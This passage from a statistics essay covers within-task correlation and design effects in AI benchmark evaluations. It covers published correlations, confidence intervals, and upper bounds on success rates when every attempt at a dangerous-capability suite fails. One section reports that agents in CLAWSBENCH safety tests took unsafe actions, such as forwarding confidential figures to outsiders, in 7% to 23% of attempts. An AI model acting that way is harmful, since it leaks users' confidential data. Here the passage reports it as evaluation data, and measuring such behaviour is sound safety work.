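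Medical data have the same problem. Martin, Girling and colleagues (2016), in *Intra-cluster and inter-period correlation coefficients for cross-sectional cluster randomised controlled trials*, calculated both versions for 112,633 diabetes patients at 430 British general practices. For insulin use, recorded for 59% of patients, the correlation was 0.113 on the log-odds scale and 0.081 on the probability scale. For a first stroke, which affected 0.4%, the figures were 0.274 and 0.010. At a practice with the study's median of 241 diabetes patients, the log-odds figure for stroke would give a design effect of about 67, while the probability-scale figure, which is the correct one to use, gives 3.4.

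Martin and colleagues conclude that only the probability-scale correlation should be used in a design effect, even if the researchers will analyse their data with a logistic model. They note that some packages, including Stata, report the log-odds correlation after fitting such a model. An evaluator who copies a correlation from software output therefore needs to check its scale first.

Converting between the scales requires the average success rate as well as sigma². Roberts and colleagues use numerical integration to average p and p² over the normal distribution of log-odds, which gives mu and E[p_i²]. The formula at the start of this section then gives the probability-scale correlation. They also work in reverse, choosing a mean and a probability-scale correlation and solving for the normal distribution that produces them. So the same mu and rho can come from a logistic model or a beta-binomial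 one.

Even on the right scale, a correlation estimated at one success rate may not hold at another. *How should a cluster randomized trial be analyzed?* recommends estimating the correlation separately in each arm of a medical trial, because for pass/fail outcomes it depends on how common the outcome is. In an AI evaluation, the equivalent would be a separate estimate for each model, even if all the models attempt the same tasks. The log-odds version is better for comparing how strongly results cluster at very different success rates, because a uniform shift in log-odds doesn't change it.

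## How strong is within-task correlation in real AI evaluations?

The examples so far have mostly used correlations of 0.3 and 0.7, and both are realistic. The published intraclass correlations in the studies below range from 0.30 to 0.96. A set of banking tasks has a correlation as low as 0.12, calculated from its published success rates.

### What the studies measured

Zhou and colleagues used 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises that checks submitted code automatically. They ran sixteen models five times on every problem with each of two prompts. Their summary figures exclude o4-mini, because users can't set its temperature, and a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash that had different output limits on different halves of the problems. With the more detailed prompt, the within-task correlation for the other fourteen models ranged from 0.59 for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.95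 for Qwen-Turbo, with a median of 0.74. With the shorter prompt, the median was 0.77, and no model's correlation differed by more than 0.09 between the two prompts.

These values are high because the models usually got the same result in all five runs of a problem. This happened on about 80% of the problems on average, and on about 65% for the least consistent model. But with only 99 problems, the estimate for any one model is still quite uncertain. The 95% interval for Gemini 3 Flash runs from 0.44 to 0.71.

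Mustahsan and colleagues gave GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, 64 attempts at each of 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants that requires reasoning, calculation and tool use. GAIA has three levels, and Level 3 has the longest and most open-ended questions. For GPT-4o, the within-task correlation was 0.56 on Level 1, 0.66 on Level 2 and 0.30 on Level 3. For GPT-5, it was 0.77, 0.75 and 0.63. On a random sample of 50 GAIA questions, the correlations for seven models were all between 0.67 and 0.77.

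They also tested eight models, some with web search, on 50 questions from FRAMES, where a model has to combine facts from several documents. The correlations were between 0.50 and 0.74. A "deep research" agent, which spends much longer on each question, had a correlation of 0.62 on GAIA and 0.66 on FRAMES. However, it made only eight attempts per question, and their method somewhat overstates the correlation with so few attempts.

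The correlation was lower for office work. *CLAWSBENCH* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 44 tasks in simulated versions of Slack, Gmail and three other Google services. In a pilot, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted 40 of these tasks thirty times each. The paper reports a correlation of 0.48 from the pilot but doesn't specify whether it refers to completing tasks or to taking unsafe actions, which are scored separately.

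Language models also grade other models' answers, and evaluators often combine several verdicts on the same answer. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) tested whether the extra verdicts help. Seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters judged whether 150 answers from the VerifyBench benchmark agreed with a reference answer. Each model gave ten verdicts per answer under each of three prompts. The correlation between verdicts on the same answer ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten verdicts were equivalent to 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. On a harder set of 100 answers, the correlation ranged from 0.32 to 0.96.

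Zhang and Martinez calculated these correlations separately for correct and incorrect answers. A competent grader accepts most correct answers and rejects most incorrect ones, so the correlation across all answers would usually have been higher. Separating the two isolates the grader's tendency to repeat a mistake. If a grader misjudges an answer once, it will probably do so again, and a majority vote among its verdicts won't correct the mistake.

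The banking tasks come from *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026). Four models made eight attempts at each of 50 tasks. Half of the tasks had a single set of instructions, and the other half involved a conversation with a simulated bank employee. An attempt passed only if it met every requirement.

The table adds the design effect that each correlation would produce at ten attempts per task, since the actual number of attempts varied from 5 to 64:

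| Study | Tasks | Attempts per task | rho | Design effect at 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, 14 models | 99 programming problems | 5 | 0.59–0.95 | 6.3–9.6 |
| Mustahsan and colleagues, 2 models | 26 to 86 GAIA questions per level | 64 | 0.30–0.77 | 3.7–8.0 |
| Mustahsan and colleagues, 7 models | 50 GAIA questions | 64 | 0.67–0.77 | 7.0–7.9 |
| Mustahsan and colleagues, 8 models | 50 FRAMES questions | 64 | 0.50–0.74 | 5.5–7.6 |
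| Li and colleagues, 1 model | 40 office tasks | 30 | 0.48 | 5.3 |
| Rupawalla, 4 models | 25 banking tasks of each type | 8 | 0.12–0.75 | 2.0–7.7 |
| Zhang and Martinez, 7 models | 150 answers to judge | 10 | 0.50–0.93 | 5.5–9.4 |

With ten attempts per task, the naive variance would be too small by a factor of at least two in every study, and usually five or more.

Buran and Čadek found related evidence on AIME 2025 and Toolathlon, where results still varied more than expected after they allowed for task difficulty and agent ability. One explanation is that agents have specific strengths and weaknesses, so an agent may reliably fail a task that it would be expected to pass half the time given its general ability. Buran and Čadek's fitted parameter measures only this leftover variation, so it isn't comparable with the correlations in the table.

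### A check against a published interval

A large design effect should show up in the width of a confidence interval. On GAIA Level 1, GPT-4o made 64 attempts at each of 53 questions, or 3,392 in total, and succeeded in 22.7% of them. If the attempts had been independent, the 95% interval would have been

1.96 × √(0.227 × 0.773 / 3,392) = 0.014,

or plus or minus 1.4 percentage points. The interval that Mustahsan and colleagues published runs from 14.0% to 31.4%, which is plus or minus 8.7 points and 6.2 times as wide.

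Their correlation of 0.561 gives a design effect of 1 + 63 × 0.561, or 36.3, whose square root is 6.0. The small remaining difference arises because the multiplier for a 95% confidence interval with 53 questions is about 2.01 instead of 1.96. The 3,392 attempts gave about as much precision as 93 independent ones.

The published interval matches a calculation that treats each question's success rate as one observation, and it can't come from the naive formula that Mustahsan and colleagues recommend in their text. The variance of the 53 success rates was 0.100, so the standard error is √(0.100/53), or 4.3 points, and multiplying by 2.01 gives 8.7. Five of their six intervals for the separate GAIA levels also match this method. The exception is GPT-5 on Level 1, where they published plus or minus 9.4 points but the variance implies 11.9.

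### Working out the correlation from published results

Readers can often calculate rho when a report doesn't state it. They need the average success rate and the chance that two attempts at the same task both pass. That chance is the average of p_i² over tasks, so the variance formula from the previous section becomes

rho = (chance that both pass − mu²) / (mu(1 − mu)).

Rupawalla publishes this chance for Bank-World under the name pass^2. If a model passes c of its eight attempts at a task, the fraction of pairs in which both attempts pass is c(c − 1)/56, and pass^2 is the average of this fraction over the 25 tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 42.5% of its attempts at the conversational tasks, with a pass^2 of 36.29%. Its correlation is therefore

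(0.3629 − 0.425²) / (0.425 × 0.575) = 0.75.

The same calculation for every model gives:

| Tasks | Model | Average success rate | Both of two attempts pass | rho | Effective size of 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single instruction | Gemini 4 Argon | 38.5% | 24.4% | 0.41 | 52 |
| Single instruction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.0% | 32.7% | 0.62 | 38 |
| Single instruction | Grok 4.7 | 34.0% | 16.4% | 0.22 | 79 |
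| Single instruction | GPT-6.1 Sol | 55.0% | 44.1% | 0.56 | 41 |
| Conversation | Gemini 4 Argon | 36.5% | 20.3% | 0.30 | 64 |
| Conversation | Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.0% | 29.6% | 0.41 | 51 |
| Conversation | Grok 4.7 | 36.5% | 16.0% | 0.12 | 111 |
| Conversation | GPT-6.1 Sol | 42.5% | 36.3% | 0.75 | 32 |

Grok and Sol had fairly similar success rates on the conversational tasks, but their successes were spread very differently across tasks. Sol solved five of the 25 tasks every time and eleven never. Grok solved no task every time and failed only three every time. Two hundred attempts therefore gave more than three times as much information about Grok's average as about Sol's.

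With only 25 tasks, the square of the measured average tends to overstate mu², so the formula gives slightly low values. Correcting for this raises each value by about 0.01, much less than the uncertainty from having so few tasks.

A confidence interval can also be used to estimate rho if the evaluator calculated it by resampling whole tasks. The squared ratio of its width to the naive interval's width approximates the design effect. Subtracting 1 from the design effect and dividing by m − 1 gives rho. For Grok on the conversational tasks, Rupawalla's interval is ±9.0 points and the naive interval is ±6.7, so the design effect is about 1.8 and rho is about 0.12, which agrees with the table. The same method gives 0.74 for Sol.

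Many reports instead publish pass@2, the chance that at least one of two attempts succeeds. It equals 2mu minus the chance that both succeed, so a reader can calculate rho from the average success rate and pass@2 if both figures come from the same tasks and setup.

### Why the values differ so much

Some of the correlation comes from models repeating the same mistake. In one of Rupawalla's tasks, the agent has to distribute $40,000 among business partners. Opus and Sol each divided it correctly in all eight attempts, while Gemini got it wrong eight times and Grok seven times. All fifteen wrong attempts made the same payments, apparently because the agents had left out $275 that somebody owed the business. Gemini would probably have made the same error on a ninth attempt.

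Lowering the temperature can have little measured effect on how similar attempts at a task are, though one might expect it to make them more alike. In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) ran several combinations of benchmark and reasoning strategy at temperatures of 0, 0.35 and 0.7. Scores from repeated runs varied about as much at 0 as at 0.7, and in some cases more. When the problems stay the same, that variation comes from within-task variance, so the attempts were not noticeably more alike at the lower temperature.

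Some of those strategies call a model many times to produce one answer, which gives small differences more chances to grow, so the result may not apply to a single call. Still, evaluators can't infer rho from the temperature alone. Zhang and Martinez measured correlations of up to 0.96 at a temperature of 0.7.

Rho also depends on how widely difficulty varies across the suite. The strong model in the previous section, with success rates of 90% on easy tasks and 10% on hard ones, had a rho of 0.64. With rates of 70% and 30%, the average would still be 50%, but rho would be only 0.16. Zhou and colleagues attribute part of their high values to a shortage of medium-difficulty problems. Dropping the tasks that a model always or never solves removes much of the between-task variance, and with it much of the correlation.

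A high rho does not by itself show that a model is more dependable. A model whose attempts at the same task vary less can have a lower rho if it succeeds nearly all of the time, because its success rate then also varies little between tasks. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 87% of its runs and GPT-4.1 passed 60%. Gemini had the smaller within-task variance (0.039 compared with 0.055), but its between-task variance was also smaller (0.077 compared with 0.188). Its rho was therefore 0.66, below GPT-4.1's 0.78.

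A low success rate can have the same effect. GPT-4o answered only 6.6% of its attempts at GAIA Level 3 correctly, and its correlation there was the lowest that Mustahsan and colleagues found. But a low success rate doesn't guarantee a low correlation. Qwen3-235B had a success rate of just 13% on the sample of 50 GAIA questions, and its correlation was 0.74. By the inequality in the previous section, there must have been at least one question that it had at least a 77% chance of answering correctly.

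Random events outside the model lower rho by making results vary between attempts at the same task. Mustahsan and colleagues counted any attempt that took longer than two minutes as a failure, so a slow web service could turn a pass into a fail. On LeetCode, 7.3% of runs exceeded the time limit, and the site's timing can differ even for identical code. In Rupawalla's conversational tasks, another language model wrote the bank employee's replies, so the conversation could take a different course each time. Three of the four models had a lower correlation on those tasks than on single-instruction tasks, but the fourth, Sol, had a higher one. The two sets also contained different tasks, so the replies may not explain the lower correlations.

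No simple rule predicts the correlation for a new model. Zhang and Martinez found no apparent relationship between the correlation and a model's size or family. They also had each model rate the difficulty of every answer it judged. The ratings explained at most 35% of the excess variance, and less than 15% for most of the models that could be checked. Knowing the suite doesn't help much either, since the conversational banking tasks alone produced values from 0.12 to 0.75.

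### Rare successes and dangerous tasks

None of these studies tested models on a suite for dangerous capabilities such as cyberattacks. They also contain very little evidence from models that almost never succeed, which is when developers most want to argue from failures. Of the correlations above, only GPT-4o's 0.30 on GAIA Level 3 comes from a success rate below 10%. That level has 26 questions, and GPT-4o's success rates on them add up to only about 1.7, so a few questions largely determine the estimate.

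The 24 safety tasks in CLAWSBENCH (Li et al.) are somewhat closer. They tempt an agent into harmful actions, such as forwarding confidential figures to outsiders. They measure whether an agent misbehaves rather than whether it can do something dangerous, but the harmful actions were fairly rare. Six models running in the same software with full instructions took unsafe actions in 7% to 23% of attempts.

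Li and colleagues made five attempts per task and calculated their intervals by resampling tasks, so the method used for Bank-World applies here. Claude Opus 4.6 acted unsafely in 23% of attempts, with an interval from 8% to 40%. That is about twice as wide as the naive interval and implies a correlation of nearly 0.9. Across the six models, the implied correlations range from roughly 0.3 to 0.9. These estimates are approximate because the published percentages are rounded and there are few tasks.

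Without those instructions, unsafe actions were rarer still, mostly because the agents did very little. Gemini 3.1 Pro acted unsafely in 4% of attempts, or about five out of 120, with an interval of 0% to 12%. If those five attempts had been on five different tasks, resampling would have given an upper limit below 8%. The actual limit of 12% suggests that at least four of them were on the same task, which would put rho at about 0.6 or higher. One agent on 24 tasks is weak evidence, but its unsafe attempts do seem to have clustered.

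The developer's thousand failures on twenty tasks would be equivalent to about 150 independent attempts under Grok's published correlation on the conversational banking tasks, but to only 27 under Sol's. Both models passed more than a third of their attempts at the banking tasks, whereas the developer's model has passed none of its own, so the developer has no good reason to prefer either value.

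## Which claims does the design effect apply to?

The developer needs a value for rho only if the claim extends beyond the twenty tasks tested. A fixed-task claim is about the model's success on exactly those tasks. A population-of-tasks claim is about a wider class, such as all network intrusions of a certain difficulty, of which the tested tasks are treated as a sample. The formula 1 + (m − 1)rho applies to population-of-tasks claims. For a fixed-task claim, correlation between attempts does not reduce precision, and the usual binomial interval is too wide.

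### Two variances for one result

Let p̄ be the average success probability over the tested tasks and mu, as before, the average over the class. The measured success rate estimates both. Its likely error depends on what would change if someone repeated the evaluation.

For a fixed-task claim, a repeat would use the same twenty tasks, and only the luck of each run would change. The measured rate on task i is the average of m independent attempts, so its variance is p_i(1 − p_i)/m. Averaging over tasks means adding up T of these variances and dividing by T²:

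variance around p̄ = (1/T²) × [sum of p_i(1 − p_i)/m] = within-task variance / (Tm).

For a population-of-tasks claim, a repeat would start with twenty new tasks. Then p̄ would vary too, which adds the between-task variance divided by T. The sum is the variance of the average from the derivation of the design effect:

variance around mu = between-task variance / T + within-task variance / (Tm).

The pooled binomial formula divides the total variance V by the number of attempts. Since V is the sum of the between-task and within-task variances,

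pooled variance = between-task variance / (Tm) + within-task variance / (Tm).

All three formulas have the same within-task term, but they treat between-task variance differently. The fixed-task formula omits it because no new tasks are drawn, the population formula divides it by the number of tasks, and pooling divides it by the total number of attempts. The pooled variance is therefore too large for a claim about the tested tasks and, with more than one attempt per task, too small for a claim about the class.

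Dividing these variances by V/(Tm) gives the design effects, which are 1 + (m − 1)rho for the population claim and 1 − rho for the fixed-task claim. A higher correlation therefore makes a fixed-task estimate more precise. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) describes the limiting case, in which a model always solves half of the problems and never solves the other half. Every run of the benchmark then gives 50%, so the score has no sampling error as a measure of performance on those problems.

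As an example, suppose that a different model passes half of its thousand attempts at the developer's twenty tasks, with a rho of 0.7:

| Target or method | Variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Average on these twenty tasks | 0.075/1,000 | 0.9 points |
| Pooled binomial | 0.25/1,000 | 1.6 points |
| Average over the class | 0.175/20 + 0.075/1,000 | 9.4 points |

The developer's own model has no successes, so its estimated variances would all be zero. When there are no successes, a bound should replace the standard error, but the same two targets apply.

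### Pooled intervals on 99 programming problems

Zhou and colleagues calculated all three intervals for the models that they ran five times on each LeetCode problem. These are the widths of the 95% intervals for three of the models, in percentage points:

| Model | rho | These 99 problems | Pooled | New problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.59 | 4.4 | 6.9 | 13.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.78 | 4.1 | 8.6 | 18.2 |
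| Qwen-Turbo | 0.95 | 1.9 | 8.4 | 18.6 |

Across fourteen models, the pooled interval was a median 1.96 times too wide for claims about the fixed set of problems and a median 2.05 times too narrow for claims about new problems. At the median intraclass correlation (rho) of 0.744, the formulas predict similar factors of 1.98, the square root of 1/(1 − rho), and 1.99, the square root of the usual design effect.

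Zhou and colleagues then checked how often each interval contains the right answer. They simulated a thousand data sets for each of three models, drawing the p_i from a beta distribution fitted to that model's results. Because they knew the true averages, they could count how often a nominal 95% interval contained them:

| Interval | Contains the class average | Contains the average of the tested problems |
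|---|---|---|
| Fixed-task formula | 11.7–48.4% | 91.3–94.5% |
| Pooled | 60.2–71.5% | 99.6–100% |
| Resampling problems, then runs | 94.9–95.6% | 100% |

Using the fixed-task interval for a claim about new problems is the worst mistake in the table. For the model with the highest correlation, that interval did not contain the class average in 88% of the data sets.

Coverage of almost 100% comes from intervals so wide that they hide real differences. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite passed 69.1% of its runs and Qwen-Plus, the next model on the leaderboard, passed 63.6%. Using the within-task variances that Zhou and colleagues report, the difference on those 99 problems is 5.5 points, plus or minus 3.1, so Gemini was almost certainly better on that set. When they resampled the problems, however, they could not separate the two models at the 95% level, or eleven of the other fourteen neighbouring pairs.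 The results therefore do not establish whether Gemini would do better on another 99 problems.

### How others choose the target

Much current practice goes back to *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which assumes that an evaluation's questions are drawn at random from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" super-population. This assumption lets an evaluator draw conclusions about the skill the questions are meant to measure. When a model answers each question several times, Miller averages the scores for each question and calculates the standard error from those averages. He warns against pooling all the answers to calculate it.

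Miller's error bars are therefore for claims about a population of tasks. They have become something of a default. Miller notes that Inspect, an open-source framework for running evaluations, has a built-in function for his basic formula. *evalci* (2026), which presents a Python library for comparing models, also draws on his methods. It describes an evaluation as a fixed set of items whose result estimates a population quantity, which conflates performance on those items with performance across the population.

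One of Miller's examples shows that lowering the temperature can narrow the interval for a fixed set of questions while widening the interval for the wider class they represent. In the example, the model's chances of answering true/false questions correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the between-task variance is 1/12 and the within-task variance is 1/6. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives its likelier answer, so every p_i becomes 0 or 1. The within-task variance disappears and the between-task variance triples to 1/4. An interval for these questions would shrink to zero width, but for an evaluator who had been averaging many answers per question, the interval for the wider class would grow by 73%. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, unless the purpose is to study the model at that temperature.

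A hierarchical model can serve both targets. It typically gives each task its own effect and assumes that all the effects come from a common distribution. An evaluator can average over the fitted effects to get an interval for the tested tasks, or draw new effects from the distribution to get one for new tasks, but has to decide which interval to report. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework of this type from AISI, designed for nested evaluations that are expensive to run.

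The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) officially named the two targets in *New Report*, its February 2026 announcement of the publication AI 800-3. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy is performance across the broader universe of similar questions. NIST compared methods on results from 22 language models and three benchmarks. The simplest method divides the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions, much as Miller does. NIST found that this method gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. It also notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, as Gemini and Qwen did on LeetCode.

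NIST gives an example of two sets of reasoning questions on which a group of models averaged about 83%. One set asks about simple tables of data and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. Compared with the logic questions, the models were more consistent from run to run on each table question, but their success varied more from one table question to another. With equal numbers of questions and runs, the table questions would therefore give a more precise score for the questions tested but a less precise one for questions of that type in general.

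According to Ye, the right target depends on the purpose. The fixed problems are the right target for reporting a score on a published benchmark, comparing two models on the same problems or auditing a fixed collection of items. The wider class is the right target if the problems stand in for a population of tasks, as when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

### Nobody drew the tasks at random

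An obvious objection is that evaluators do not sample tasks from a defined population. They write tasks themselves, adapt them from competitions or take what is available, and there is no list of all possible cyberattack tasks from which to draw twenty. The class average mu is then the average of an undefined population, and the between-task term measures the error from sampling that did not happen.

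Researchers who use the population formula largely concede this. Kübler and colleagues model benchmark examples as independent draws but acknowledge that people may have picked them by hand. Zhou and colleagues used the hundred most recent free problems on LeetCode. They call their population reading "an idealisation" because these problems are a complete count of one period, not a random sample even of recent LeetCode problems.

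*GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring cultural values in language models, summarises a related argument from econometrics. Alberto Abadie and colleagues showed that whether to cluster depends on how the researchers sampled their units and assigned treatments, and that correlation within clusters is not enough to decide it. By this argument, a rho of 0.7 justifies a design effect only if the evaluator also treats the tasks as a sample from a larger set.

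The objection is correct, but it doesn't justify the pooled interval. If there is no wider class of tasks, the record supports only a claim about these fixed tasks, and pooling is wrong for that claim too. The developer also has to stop saying that the model lacks the ability, because it is inconsistent to make that general claim and then omit the between-task term on the grounds that there is no population of tasks.

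The developer could create a population to sample from. It could take a public register of software vulnerabilities, pick entries at random and build a task around each. Or it could write a specification and have several people write tasks from it independently, in which case the population is every task this process might produce. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) satisfies the random-sampling assumption because it draws questions at random from a defined question bank. The resulting claim covers only the register, the process or the bank, so someone still has to argue that real attacks resemble that population. The developer also has to build every task the draw selects, including the difficult ones, because the sample is no longer random if it replaces those with easier ones.

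Task authors also reuse ideas, and twenty tasks that share ideas give less information than twenty independent draws. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) tests this on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems generated from templates. With a hundred problems from a hundred sources, the ordinary confidence interval contained the right value 99% of the time. With ten problems from each of ten sources, coverage fell to 54%, because the true spread of scores tripled while the interval stayed the same width. Applying the design effect with sources as the clusters corrects for this, raising the standard error from about 3.4 to 9.4 points, close to the measured 9.2.

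Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, grouped the prompts in four sets of security tests by similarity of wording. They concluded that counting every prompt separately overstates the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. At those rates, the developer's twenty tasks would count as about 4 to 15 independent tasks. This range is only an illustration, because their method assumes that similarly worded prompts have the same success probability, and they tested two small models on short prompts, not agents on long tasks.

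The developer could instead keep its hand-picked tasks and assume, as Kübler and colleagues do, that they behave like independent draws from some distribution. This requires no setup, but the developer can't tell from the results whether the tasks left out resemble the tasks included. Suppose the developer discards every draft task that an older model can solve, to keep the suite difficult. If the new model can solve exactly the same drafts as the old one, it will fail all twenty that remain, whatever share of the drafts it can solve. No interval calculated from those twenty would account for this error, because it comes from how the tasks were selected.

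The remaining option is to make only the fixed-task claim. This claim needs no assumption about other tasks and makes full use of the thousand attempts, but it gives no statistical information about a twenty-first task. The developer can still argue that the twenty tasks are easier than any real attack, so failure on them suggests failure in a real attack. That argument depends on expert judgement about the tasks, and a fiftieth attempt at each adds little support for it.

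For a safety argument, the between-task term is best read as a minimum, because it covers only the error from a random draw, and hand-picking tasks usually adds an error of unknown size. But a suite built to cover every type of task in proportion may have less error than a random draw, as stratified samples do in surveys. Its builder would have to show what the types are and how the suite covers them.

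Whichever option the developer takes, it can at least declare the target before running the evaluation. *Aggregate Disambiguation Systems* (2026) recommends that evaluators state whether a catalogue is a finite target, a random sample from a named distribution or an approximation with a justified margin, and warns against "treating a benchmark list as a population".

### When the suite is a large share of its class

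Sometimes the class is a short list. A company may want to know how a model performs on the 40 known weaknesses in its own network, but have the budget to build tasks for only 20 of them. Statisticians then use a finite-population view. *Tighter Confidence Intervals under Without Replacement Sampling via Empirical Rate Functions* (2026) describes the items as fixed quantities, with the only randomness coming from the choice of which ones to observe.

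If the class contains M tasks and the evaluator picks T of them at random without repeats, the average of the chosen tasks varies less than under independent draws, because each draw uses up part of the class. The finite-population correction multiplies the between-task term by (M − T)/(M − 1):

variance around the class average = (between-task variance / T) × (M − T)/(M − 1) + within-task variance / (Tm).

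With an infinite class, the correction is 1 and this is the population formula. If the suite is the entire class, the correction is 0 and the fixed-task formula remains. For the model that passes half of its attempts, with a rho of 0.7 in each class:

| Tasks in the class | Tasks tested | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 20 | 9.4 points |
| 200 | 20 | 8.9 points |
| 40 | 20 | 6.8 points |
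| 25 | 20 | 4.4 points |
| 20 | 20 | 0.9 points |

*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) applies the correction to samples from a benchmark. The correction reduces the standard error by 5% if the sample is a tenth of the benchmark and by 29% if it is half. Below a tenth, it is hardly worth calculating. It does not change the within-task term, because testing every task in the class once would still leave random variation between runs.

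Zhou and colleagues could define only one population, the recent free problems on LeetCode, and they had practically all of them, so their fixed-task interval is the appropriate one. The correction may also help explain the 99% coverage for problems from a hundred sources. *How Many Sources* notes that sampling without replacement made scores vary less in that design, while the ordinary standard error does not correct for this.

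The formula requires every task to have the same chance of selection. *Efficient Evaluation* does not meet this requirement because it draws some questions more often than others by design. A version of its method that avoids drawing the same question twice produced intervals that missed the true value too often at moderate and large budgets, and the paper recommends allowing repeats.

If the class is small enough, the evaluator can do without random selection. Suppose the model averages 50% on 20 tasks from a class of 25. The average over all 25 must then be between 40% (if the model always fails the other five) and 60% (if it always solves them). With random selection, the 95% interval would be about 41% to 59%, which is only slightly narrower. But if the class had 200 tasks, the guaranteed range would be 5% to 95%.

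### One network, ten attempts

AISI's network The Last Ones is the opposite extreme, a single task from a class of unknown size. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. For a claim about this task alone, the binomial model holds because every attempt has the same success probability, and the exact two-sided 95% interval for that probability is 7% to 65%.

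According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, a later checkpoint succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. The interval for its success rate is 26% to 88%. A standard exact test comparing the two versions gives a p-value of 0.37, so the improvement on this network could easily be luck. More attempts would help here. If one version succeeded in 30 of 100 attempts and the other in 60 of 100, the difference would be very unlikely to be luck.

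Repeated attempts at one corporate network can't give a margin of error for corporate networks in general, no matter how many attempts there are. To estimate the between-task variance, an evaluator adds up the squared differences between each task's success rate and the average, divides by T − 1 and subtracts the part due to run-to-run noise. With one task, the sum and the divisor are both zero, so the data are compatible with any rho from 0 to 1. Even if 30% were the right average for the class, the standard error could be anywhere from 14 points, if all networks were equally hard for the model, to 46 points, if the model always completed some and never completed others.

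The missing information has to come from other networks. *How Many Sources* makes the same point about benchmarks with too few sources to estimate the variation between them, and instead estimates it from a pilot on a wider set. An evaluator could similarly take a value of rho from another suite, but published values differ so much that this would be little more than a guess.

A second network makes the calculation possible, but the result is too imprecise to be useful. The later Mythos checkpoint's success rates of 60% on The Last Ones and 30% on Cooling Tower average 45%, with a standard error of 15 points. With only two tasks, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 12.7 instead of the usual 1.96, so the margin is plus or minus 191 points and the interval includes every possible success rate. Cluster-robust standard errors and bootstraps that resample whole tasks are the standard tools for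 claims about a population of tasks, but they don't solve this problem. *GYROval* cites about fifty clusters as the usual minimum for cluster-robust errors, which tend to be too small with fewer. Adding a third network would reduce the multiplier to 4.3, whereas another thousand attempts at the first two would leave it unchanged.

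## How far off is the usual upper bound when every attempt fails?

In the running example, the naive bound of 0.30% can be too low by a factor of up to 46. To find out how much too low it is, the developer can calculate the probability that every attempt fails at each value of mu, the average success probability over the class of tasks. This probability depends on how the p_i vary from task to task, not only on rho.

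### The chance of a clean record

A record is clean if it contains no successes. For a task with success probability p_i, all m attempts fail with probability (1 − p_i)^m. Before the developer draws the task, the chance that it will come out clean is the average of this over the class. With T tasks drawn independently,

chance of a clean record = (E[(1 − p_i)^m])^T.

The 95% upper bound is the highest mu at which the chance that every attempt fails is still 5%. With twenty tasks, the chance that all attempts on any one task fail must then be 0.05^(1/20), or 86.1%.

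This chance has a lower and an upper limit for any given mu. The curve (1 − p)^m is convex, so its average over different values of p is at least its value at the average, (1 − mu)^m. The two are equal when every task has the same p_i. In the other direction, failing all m attempts can't be more likely than failing the first, so the average is at most 1 − mu. It reaches that limit when the model either always or never solves each task. Raising everything to the power T gives

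(1 − mu)^(Tm) ≤ chance of a clean record ≤ (1 − mu)^T.

If mu were above 13.9%, the right-hand side would be below 5%. The task-level bound is therefore valid for any correlation and any distribution of the p_i, as long as the developer drew the tasks independently from the class. The naive bound comes from the left-hand side and is correct only if all tasks have the same success rate. For small success rates, each bound is about 3 divided by its sample size, so the naive bound can be too low by a factor close to the number of attempts per task.

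A developer who wants a bound that holds at any correlation can calculate in advance how many tasks are needed. A bound below 5% requires 59 tasks with no successes, and a bound below 1% requires 299, with only one attempt needed per task.

### Bounds for a thousand failures

Any bound between 0.30% and 13.9% needs an assumption about the correlation. In the beta-binomial model, each failure at a task raises that task's beta parameter by 1, so after j failures the next attempt fails with probability (beta + j)/(alpha + beta + j). The chance that all m attempts fail is the product of these probabilities:

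[beta/(alpha + beta)] × [(beta + 1)/(alpha + beta + 1)] × … × [(beta + m − 1)/(alpha + beta + m − 1)].

The sum alpha + beta equals 1/rho − 1, and alpha is mu times that sum. For a given rho, a computer can then try values of mu until the product equals 86.1%, and that mu is the upper bound. The bound is 1.9% when rho is 0.3 (a sum of 2.33) and 5.5% when rho is 0.7 (a sum of 0.43).

Another method replaces N in the binomial formula with the effective sample size. For the thousand attempts, that is 63.7 at a correlation of 0.3 and 28.3 at 0.7. The upper bounds are then 1 − 0.05^(1/63.7), or 4.6%, and 1 − 0.05^(1/28.3), or 10.0%.

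The table also shows the lowest and highest bounds that any distribution of the p_i could give at each correlation:

| 95% upper bound on mu | rho = 0.1 | rho = 0.3 | rho = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.30% | 0.30% | 0.30% |
| Most favourable distribution | 0.33% | 0.42% | 0.95% |
| Beta-binomial | 0.86% | 1.9% | 5.5% |
| Effective sample size in the binomial formula | 1.8% | 4.6% | 10.0% |
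| Least favourable distribution | 1.6% | 4.6% | 10.2% |
| Task-level | 13.9% | 13.9% | 13.9% |

At a correlation of 0.7, which is typical of the published benchmarks, the naive bound is too low by a factor of 18 under the beta-binomial model and 34 under the least favourable distribution. A record of only failures provides little evidence about whether such a correlation is appropriate for a model that never succeeds.

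### Why the two corrections disagree

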